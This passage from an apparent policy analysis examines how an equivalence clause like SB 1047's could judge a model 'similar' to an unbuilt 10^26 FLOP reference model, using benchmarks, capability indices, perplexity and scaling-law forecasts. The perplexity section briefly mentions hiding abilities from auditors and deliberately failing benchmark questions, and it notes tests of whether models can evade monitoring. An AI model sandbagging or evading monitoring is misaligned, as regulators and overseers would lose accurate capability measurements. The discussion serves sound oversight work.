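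Whether an "all benchmarks" rule is strict or lenient depends on the provision it appears in. It made SB 1047's limited duty exemption hard to get, but as a test for coverage it would let a developer avoid coverage with one poor result. An "any benchmark" test would cover a model that was good at mathematics and little else.

An average avoids both extremes, but the result still depends on which tests are included and how they are run. Leaving out GPQA reduces Llama's deficit from 2.8 points to 1. If all four tests are included but MMLU uses the step-by-step method, with the other three scores unchanged, the deficit is 2.1. An average also counts a point on every test equally, although going from 50% to 51% on GPQA is a very different achievement from going from 92% to 93% on MMLU.

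### Putting models on one scale

A capability index tries to solve that last problem by estimating how hard each test is. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organization Epoch AI. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Ho and colleagues, and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The core of the model is one equation:

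expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, is used to convert these into an expected score. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

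In an invented example of how this affects saturated tests, the slope is 1.5, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, and the hard one has a difficulty of 4.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |
| 4 | 99% | 50% |

Going from a capability of 3 to 4 adds about 4 points on the easy test and 32 on the hard one. A rule that counts two models as similar if they score within four points of each other would therefore allow a full unit of difference in capability on the easy test but very little on the hard one. A margin set on the capability scale means the same thing at every level of capability, at least if the equation fits.

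The other advantage is that the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. This is useful for an equivalence clause because models from different years rarely have scores on the same tests. Older models may have scores on MMLU and newer ones on harder tests, and models with scores on both connect the two.

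The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing. In one account of the framework, Epoch AI measures frontier progress at about 0.6 units a year. On the ECI's scale, it finds that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. A law that used an index would have to specify the scale as well as the number.

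An index can also give the same score to a model that is strong in mathematics and one that is strong in science. Which skills count most depends on which benchmarks people happen to have written. Epoch AI used a separate mathematics index alongside the ECI to study whether progress had accelerated. These hidden differences matter more for a law concerned with weapons or cyberattacks than for tracking progress, because a model with an ordinary overall score could be unusually good at the one thing legislators feared. But SB 1047's clause was about general performance, which an index suits better than any individual test.

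Anthropic has also adapted Epoch AI's method into a separate version for its own use. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. An outsider could not check a claim that a model isn't covered if the claim relied on this version.

### How close is "similar"?

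A benchmark score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions. If the questions are a random sample of the kind of task that matters, the usual formula for a 95% interval is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

For a model that gets 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this gives:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.064

If a model scores about 70% on 198 questions, its underlying accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from about 64% to 76%. If two models each score about 70% on separate sets of 198 questions, the interval for the difference in their underlying accuracy is wider, about ±9 points.

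Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Suppose the developer's model alone gets 16 of the 198 questions right, the reference model alone gets 24 right, and both get the same result on the rest. The developer's model is then 4 points behind, with an interval of about ±6.2 points. But this calculation requires the reference model's answers to individual questions. A hypothetical model has no answers, so its score can only be forecast, and the forecast has its own error, which is probably larger.

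That difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are similar. The interval runs from 10.3 points behind to 2.2 points ahead, so the data are about as consistent with a large deficit as with a tie. Almost any two models will show no significant difference on a short enough test. With 20 questions, a score of 70% has an interval of ±20 points.

Medical researchers deal with this problem when they test whether a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. They choose a margin before the trial, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Let d be the developer's score minus the reference score, and let Δ be the margin. There are two standard tests:

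- Equivalence: the whole interval for d lies between −Δ and +Δ.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval for d lies above −Δ, however far up it goes.

The word "similar" in SB 1047's February draft required something like the first test, and the later wording, "similar or greater", corresponds to the second.

With a margin of 5 points, the example above fails the non-inferiority test, because the interval extends to 10.3 points behind. But the data also don't show that the developer's model is worse by more than 5 points, since the interval includes a lead of 2.2. Whether the law covers the model therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If someone must show non-inferiority before the law applies, this model isn't covered, and developers benefit from short, noisy tests. If the law applies unless the developer shows a real deficit, the model is covered. SB 1047 used the phrase "could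 reasonably be expected", which doesn't seem to require 95% confidence in either direction. A court might have taken the best estimate and asked whether a 4-point gap was similar.

Longer tests would shrink the uncertain zone. Suppose two models are equally good and disagree on 20% of questions, as in the example. A tester then needs about 630 questions for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 5-point margin, and about 3,900 with a 2-point margin. GPQA Diamond is far too short for either margin. MMLU, with about 14,000 test questions, is long enough, but its scores are clustered near the maximum.

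Setting the margin requires a judgment about how much lost performance the law should disregard, which no formula can provide. An index makes that judgment easier to discuss. At 14 ECI points a year, a margin of 3.5 points is about three months of progress among the best reasoning models, and legislators could reasonably debate whether that is too generous.

The published ECI scores also show how slippery "similar" becomes when several models are involved. Epoch AI gives these estimates with 90% intervals:

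| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Gemini's interval overlaps with both of the others, but the intervals of OpenAI's o1 and o3 don't overlap with each other. With a margin of 3 points on the central estimates, Gemini is similar to both o1 and o3, although those two are 4.4 points apart. A regulator that compared each new model with the last one it had covered could end up far from the original standard after a few comparisons. The date anchor would prevent this if anyone knew the anchored model's score.

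### Perplexity as the yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over a way to compare models without using benchmark questions. They were discussing voluntary limits on AI development, not an equivalence clause, but the measurement problem is nearly the same.

The measure is pre-training loss on text the model hasn't seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same quantity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

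Loss has advantages for comparing a model with a hypothetical one. A modest amount of text contains millions of tokens, so sampling error is tiny. Researchers can also forecast loss from compute more directly than they can forecast test scores.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure.

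OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its private codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These rates make it awkward to define "similar" by loss, because a margin of 0.02 would have covered about 11 months of OpenAI's progress under the old trend but covers about seven weeks under the new one.

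A bigger weakness is that a perplexity test can miss progress made after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pre-training on OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Under a perplexity test, GPT-5.2 would have counted as similar to GPT-4.

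Anthropic's reply came on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

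| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores on the index span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities" without limiting how strong a model can be.

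A low pre-training loss would be decent evidence that a model belongs under the law, but a high loss wouldn't show that it falls outside. That makes loss a poor test for an equivalence clause, which is meant to cover models that perform better than their pre-training suggests. If GPT-4.5 were the reference model, a comparison of losses would exempt o3.

These seven closed models are too few to show how common the problem is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure it using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line predicting ECI from a model's perplexity before post-training and its release date. With perplexity held constant, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The top score among such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) was not reflected in perplexity.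 On this trend, a 2026 model would score about 14 points higher than a 2024 model with the same perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but it is consistent with Kaplan's examples.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. The standard illustration, which Ivanov also uses, is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would notice a trick this crude. They worry more about cases where nobody can be sure whether a change is a trick, such as a new training objective or an odd way of dividing text into tokens. Their auditors would read the training code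 and data, and might train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives. That may be right, since a developer can also make a model fail benchmark questions on purpose.

The third objection was that if a rule restricts only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan regards as more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A loss-based equivalence clause would create the same incentive, because post-training would improve a model without bringing it any closer to being covered.

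Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' scores harder to compare, though this problem is easier to solve. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind, and he used only text written after all of his models' training data, which also deals with contamination. His results barely changed between code, web text and other material. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set for all the leading companies fairly easily.

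Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but, according to Faisal, also wants a capability score taken after post-training (such as the ECI), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would be the most useful of these for an equivalence clause because it includes what post-training adds.

Kaplan also repeated a disclosure by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A law based only on a compute threshold at that level would not cover these models. Whether an equivalence clause covered them would depend on the choice of benchmarks and the meaning of "similar".

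## How well can the scores of an unbuilt model be predicted?

The hypothetical reference model's score has to come from a scaling fit, which extends a curve from small models to more compute. Developers already make such forecasts to choose a model's size and data before expensive training runs. The forecast would matter more under an equivalence clause, because a difference of a few points could decide whether a law applied.

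### From compute to loss

A forecast usually starts with pre-training loss, which changes more smoothly than test scores do. The most common formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from models they have already trained:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since no model can fully predict what people write next.
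- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, and α determines how quickly.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training text, and β determines how quickly it shrinks.

Hoffmann and colleagues popularized the formula in 2022 in their paper on a model called Chinchilla, and it often goes by that name.

Compute links N and D. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget that makes its model larger has to train it on less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when:

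αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, moving a little compute from text to parameters lowers one source of loss exactly as much as it raises the other. Putting the best N and D back into the formula, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues do in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), gives the lowest loss attainable with C operations:

best loss = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. The amount of compute therefore determines the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given method, but the developer's model may have a higher loss.

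To illustrate the difference with invented values, let E = 1.7, A = 200, B = 500 and α = β = 0.3, so γ = 0.15.

| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, best split | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.847 |
| 10^26 FLOP, best split | 890 billion | 19 trillion | 1.804 |
| 10^26 FLOP, smaller model | 100 billion | 167 trillion | 1.827 |

The smaller model has the same loss as the best model trained with about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers often train small models on more text than the best split calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. If the hypothetical developer did the same, the bar would be lower.

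In the example, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 2.3%, so a forecast has to be very accurate to be useful. *Skaling*, a 2026 paper, tested a refined version of the formula on 112 high-compute runs that it had left out of the fit. The average error was 0.60%, while the Chinchilla formula's was nearly four times as large. On the invented curve, a 0.60% error in the loss at 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to halving or doubling the compute, and an error four times as large is equivalent to changing the compute by a factor of about ten.

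The small models also need careful tuning. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, the pattern was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it predicted them accurately. Larger models were easier to tune. An outsider who tried too few combinations on the small models could therefore get the wrong curve without realizing it.

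The distance in compute between the fitted models and the unbuilt one also limits prediction. *Practical Scaling Laws*, from May 2026, forecast the loss of seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the models in the fit. *ScAn-Bench*, a September 2026 test of extrapolation methods, extrapolates to 20 times the compute, but its language models stop at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 500,000 times below the 10^26 threshold. The effect of distance depends on the kind of error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, from March 2026, examined forecasts of the best number of training tokens. It found that a constant bias in the small runs caused the same percentage error at any distance, while a bias that drifted with compute caused errors that grew with distance.

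### From loss to a test score

SB 1047's clause referred to benchmarks, so a forecast of loss is only half of what it needed. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, add a second step. They first use the Chinchilla formula to forecast a model's task loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers on one particular test. They then convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

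accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above b. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. Weak models have a high loss and score near b. As loss falls, scores rise quickly around L₀ and then level off.

An error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score, and its size depends on where the model falls on the curve. Suppose a test with four options per question has b = 25%, a = 75 points, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.8. A loss of 0.80 gives a score of 62.5% and a loss of 0.78 gives 66.2%, so predicting 0.78 when the actual loss is 0.80 overestimates the score by 3.7 points. Near the top of the curve, the same error in loss changes the score by only about 0.2 points.

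The curve itself can be wrong too, because researchers fit it mostly to weak models. If it gives a score 3 points too high at the true loss, the two errors in this example add up to almost 7 points. The errors can also cancel out, but nobody would know that in advance.

Bhagia's team tested the method on two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The team's 16 small models together used less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets, and the larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. The average error over eight tests was about 4 points. On four of the tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 points for both models. On ARC Challenge, which consists of grade-school science questions, the forecasts were off by about 17% of the actual score.

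These are good results for so little compute, but they are hard to apply to an equivalence clause. The team forecast the scores of models that hadn't finished pre-training, let alone post-training. It also scored each possible answer separately by its probability, because models with fewer than several billion parameters can't handle the usual format, in which a model sees all the options and picks a letter. The MMLU score it forecast was therefore not the one that developers normally publish.

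A forecast can also skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. The Apple team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. Two-step methods had average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points on the same larger models, which the team attributes to compounding errors.

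Bhagia's team had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when it predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens. But the teams used different formulas, and Krajewski's team also fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters and excluded results close to random guessing. These choices probably matter more than the number of steps. Two competent experts could therefore produce quite different forecasts for the same reference model.

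### Fitting many public models at once

A regulator usually can't afford to train a series of models, and laboratories rarely publish their own small runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) offers an alternative that requires no training. It uses the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way.

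They then looked for a few weighted averages of the scores that would capture most of the differences between models. One such average, a kind of general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, capability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = θ × log(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve then relates capability to the score on any other test. All the families share that curve, so an outsider can combine models from many developers in one fit.

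The team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. It published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The predictions matched the actual scores well, even on tasks where scores had seemed to jump unpredictably. Predictions based on compute alone, which ignored differences between model families, were much less accurate.

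The method also works for closed models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, because it needs only their scores. It can express a real model's capability as effective compute, with a chosen family (Llama 2 in the paper) as the baseline.

The accurate predictions estimate a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so they are less help with the hypothetical reference model, which has no scores. An outsider would have to start from 10^26 FLOP and use the capability equation, which requires choosing a model family, and SB 1047 didn't specify one. Llama 2's values of θ and ν would give a lower reference score than a more efficient family's.

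### How the forecasts turned out

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company forecast its final loss on internal code from models trained with about 10,000 times less compute, and the forecast was very close. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute, but it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the report's graph shows only one of the six groups.

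Meta's forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covered a similar distance. Meta used its own runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to forecast the largest model's task loss on ARC Challenge, then added the older Llama 2 models to help fit the S-curve that relates loss to score. The forecast was slightly too low. The target was fairly easy because GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on the test, and at that level the S-curve is so flat that even a sizable error in the loss barely affects the score. Companies also choose which forecasts to publish, so these two examples probably make the method look better than it is.

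David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (early 2024) studied BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. According to the summary in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the overall score from compute but not individual task scores. Averaging explains part of this difference. If the forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 10 points in random directions, their average misses by only about 2. Averaging reduces random errors in a capability index in the same way, but it can't remove an error that affects every task, such as a wrong assumption about the data.

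Individual tasks seem even harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern for a task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and then fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, although both studies trained models on the same collection of web text.

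The 39% figure may be too pessimistic. The analysis counted a task as predictable if it closely followed one simple type of formula, and a task with a sudden jump might be predictable with an S-curve and enough models. But a forecaster has to choose the formula before seeing the large model's score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, shows the risk with forecasts made early in a training run. On HellaSwag, a curve based on loss fit the first 80,000 steps closely, but its prediction for step 1.4 million was 9 points off. A measure designed for that task was off by only 0.3 points, but calculating it requires a real model.

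Pimpale's team ran the test closest to a regulator's situation, because it used models from many developers. The team sorted 38 public models by release date and repeatedly used the earlier ones to predict how the best of the later ones would score on six benchmarks. Forecasts from training compute alone had a typical error of 12 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). The best method, which used release date to predict a general capability score and that score to predict the benchmark result, had a typical error of 8 points. Release date probably works better because it reflects better methods as well as more compute.

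| Forecast | Same training recipe? | Compute beyond the fitted models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss | Yes | About 10,000 times | Very small |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: ARC Challenge | Mostly | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues: eight tests | Yes | About 80 and 200 times | 4 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues: 12 tests | Yes | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average |
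| Pimpale and colleagues: six tests, from compute | No | Varied | 12 points, root-mean-square |

The studies used different tests and measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but changing the training recipe seems to increase error more than extrapolating further does. The error was largest when forecasts used one developer's models to predict another's, which is the kind of forecast an equivalence clause requires.

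Pimpale's team also forecast scores on agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. In February 2025, the team predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. That gap is larger than most of the errors above. There was already a similar gap in the team's data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the team's own simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

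The team's best guess was that a model would reach 90% with strong elicitation in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9%. The forecast was reasonable, but an interval almost two years long is a weak basis for a clause that depends on what was possible in a particular year. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

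### Why forecasts fail

Some abrupt changes in scores come from how a test is marked. Suppose an answer has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is p^10. Raising p from 60% to 70% increases the score from 0.6% to 2.8%, but raising it from 80% to 90% increases the score from 11% to 35%. As p increases steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

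Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and showed that a jump under one way of scoring can be a smooth curve under another. Forecasters can therefore use a smoother measure, as OpenAI did when it predicted the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate. This helps less with a legal test based on commonly used benchmarks, because forecasters must convert the result back into the usual score, which brings back the steep part of the curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho also note that scores on some tasks still jump under a different measure.

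A lack of models near the threshold makes these problems worse. If every model in a fit scores close to zero, the data don't show where the jump will come. Krajewski's team found that its forecasts were reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by test. The largest models it trained used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the 10^26 threshold.

In 2024, an outsider could have started much closer to the threshold, since Meta's largest Llama 3 model was only 2.6 times below it. But few models were that large, and they came from different developers, so one unusually good or bad model could have shifted the curve a lot. Frontier models are scarce by definition, and Pimpale's team had so few that some of its test periods covered only two months.

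Post-training can make the fit obsolete. Pimpale's team counted only pre-training compute and warned that reasoning models such as o1 might not follow the relationship it had found. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 supports this warning, because a forecast based on their nearly equal losses would have put all three at the same level. This affects SB 1047's date anchor, because OpenAI released both GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. Someone forecasting a 2024 reference model would have to decide, without help from a scaling fit, whether it had been trained to reason.

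### Forecasting reinforcement learning

If the reference model is a reasoning model, its forecast also has to cover reinforcement learning. The main attempt to do for reinforcement learning what the Chinchilla formula does for pre-training is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). It uses another S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

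R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited training. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

One team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). A curve fitted to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores from the rest. But the curve was extended to only twice the compute it was fitted to, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

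The ceiling also depended on details of the method. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with more. A forecaster would have to guess these details for a hypothetical developer.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the approach on a wider range of tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train one version of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to each version's results, then nearly doubled the training. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable on the data used for fitting and diverged only afterward, so a forecaster could not have known from the early data which to use. The model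 trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up for mathematics and for average scores but were unreliable for coding and planning.

Another paper from October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, makes the more skeptical argument that scaling laws don't exist for every reinforcement learning environment. It found that the best results attainable in a game called Craftax didn't follow a single straight-line law throughout training. Training on a game is very different from training a language model, but developers now train models in many environments, and each may need its own curve.

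### The average model and a single model

A forecast can describe the average score of models trained with a given amount of compute, or the score of one particular model. The second is always less certain, because individual models land above and below the average. For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard 95% ranges are:

average: forecast ± t × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

one model: forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

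Here s is a model's typical distance from the line, x is the logarithm of the target's compute, x̄ is the average log compute of the fitted models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each fitted model's log compute and x̄. The multiplier t is about 2. The range for one model is called a prediction interval, and the extra 1 under its square root accounts for the scatter of individual models.

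Suppose the fitted models are spread evenly between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, their scores typically fall 4 points from the fitted line, and the target model is at 10^26 FLOP.

| Models in the fit | Range for the average | Range for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±6.5 points | ±10.6 points |
| 200 | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |

Using data from ten times as many models makes the predicted average much more certain but makes the prediction for a single model only a little more certain. Both ranges assume the line stays straight beyond the data, so neither accounts for the chance that the trend changes.

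The relevant range depends on how a court reads the clause. The range for the average applies if the bar is the expected score of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the prediction interval applies if the bar is the score of one particular model that somebody might have built. The prediction interval also applies to a developer forecasting its own model's score before training, under either reading.

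Published work often omits the prediction interval. Krajewski's team acknowledges reporting average errors rather than calibrated intervals. *Practical Scaling Laws* gives intervals, but for loss rather than scores. Tests against real models allow a rough estimate of the interval. If the errors that Pimpale's team found follow a bell curve, a typical error of 12 points means a 95% interval of about ±23 points for a forecast from compute alone, and an error of 8 points means about ±16. These intervals are much wider than the margins of 2 to 5 points that might define "similar."

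### Which forecasts are good enough

Forecasts of loss are good enough when the small models and the large one share a recipe and the developer tunes the small ones carefully. Such forecasts have worked even when extrapolated by a factor of thousands. Average scores over many tests are also fairly predictable within one recipe, at least when the target is less than about ten times larger than the models used for the fit. An error of 2 points would be tolerable for a clause with a 5-point margin.

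Forecasts for single tasks are too unreliable to decide whether a law applies, except on tests where someone has already shown a stable trend near the threshold. Forecasts for a new recipe are even less reliable, because the old curve doesn't show what the new data or post-training will add. Comparing models with equal loss doesn't solve this, because according to the research that *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on, such models have the same capabilities only if their pre-training data is also the same.

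A developer with good records could therefore make a decent estimate of what its own 2024 recipe would have achieved with 10^26 FLOP. If legislators named one public recipe, anyone with enough compute could make this kind of estimate by training the small models, even years later.

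## How much do models trained with the same compute differ?

Part of the error in those forecasts comes from real differences between models. Two developers can spend the same amount of compute in the same year and get very different results, so the performance of "a model trained with 10^26 FLOP" is a range of possible scores. Six well-known models show how wide the range can be:

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI | 90% interval |
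|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | perhaps 4 × 10^25 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 times GPT-5's | 146.9 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
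| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | not public | 150.0 | none (fixes the scale) |

The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index is calculated only from benchmark results, without any assumptions about compute, so comparing the scores with compute isn't circular.

The compute figures are less certain. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active at a time, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of Meta's total for Llama. Chip time gives nearly the same ratio: Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists 2.6 million GPU-hours for V3 and 30.8 million for Llama. The estimates for R1 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which calls the o1 figure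 speculative. The ratio for Grok 4 and GPT-5 comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

If the o1 estimate is right, OpenAI and Meta used nearly the same compute, five months apart, to train models whose scores differ by almost 14 points. DeepSeek's two models make a cleaner comparison, because the company built R1 by training V3's pre-trained model further. The score rose by 6.6 points for a small increase in compute.

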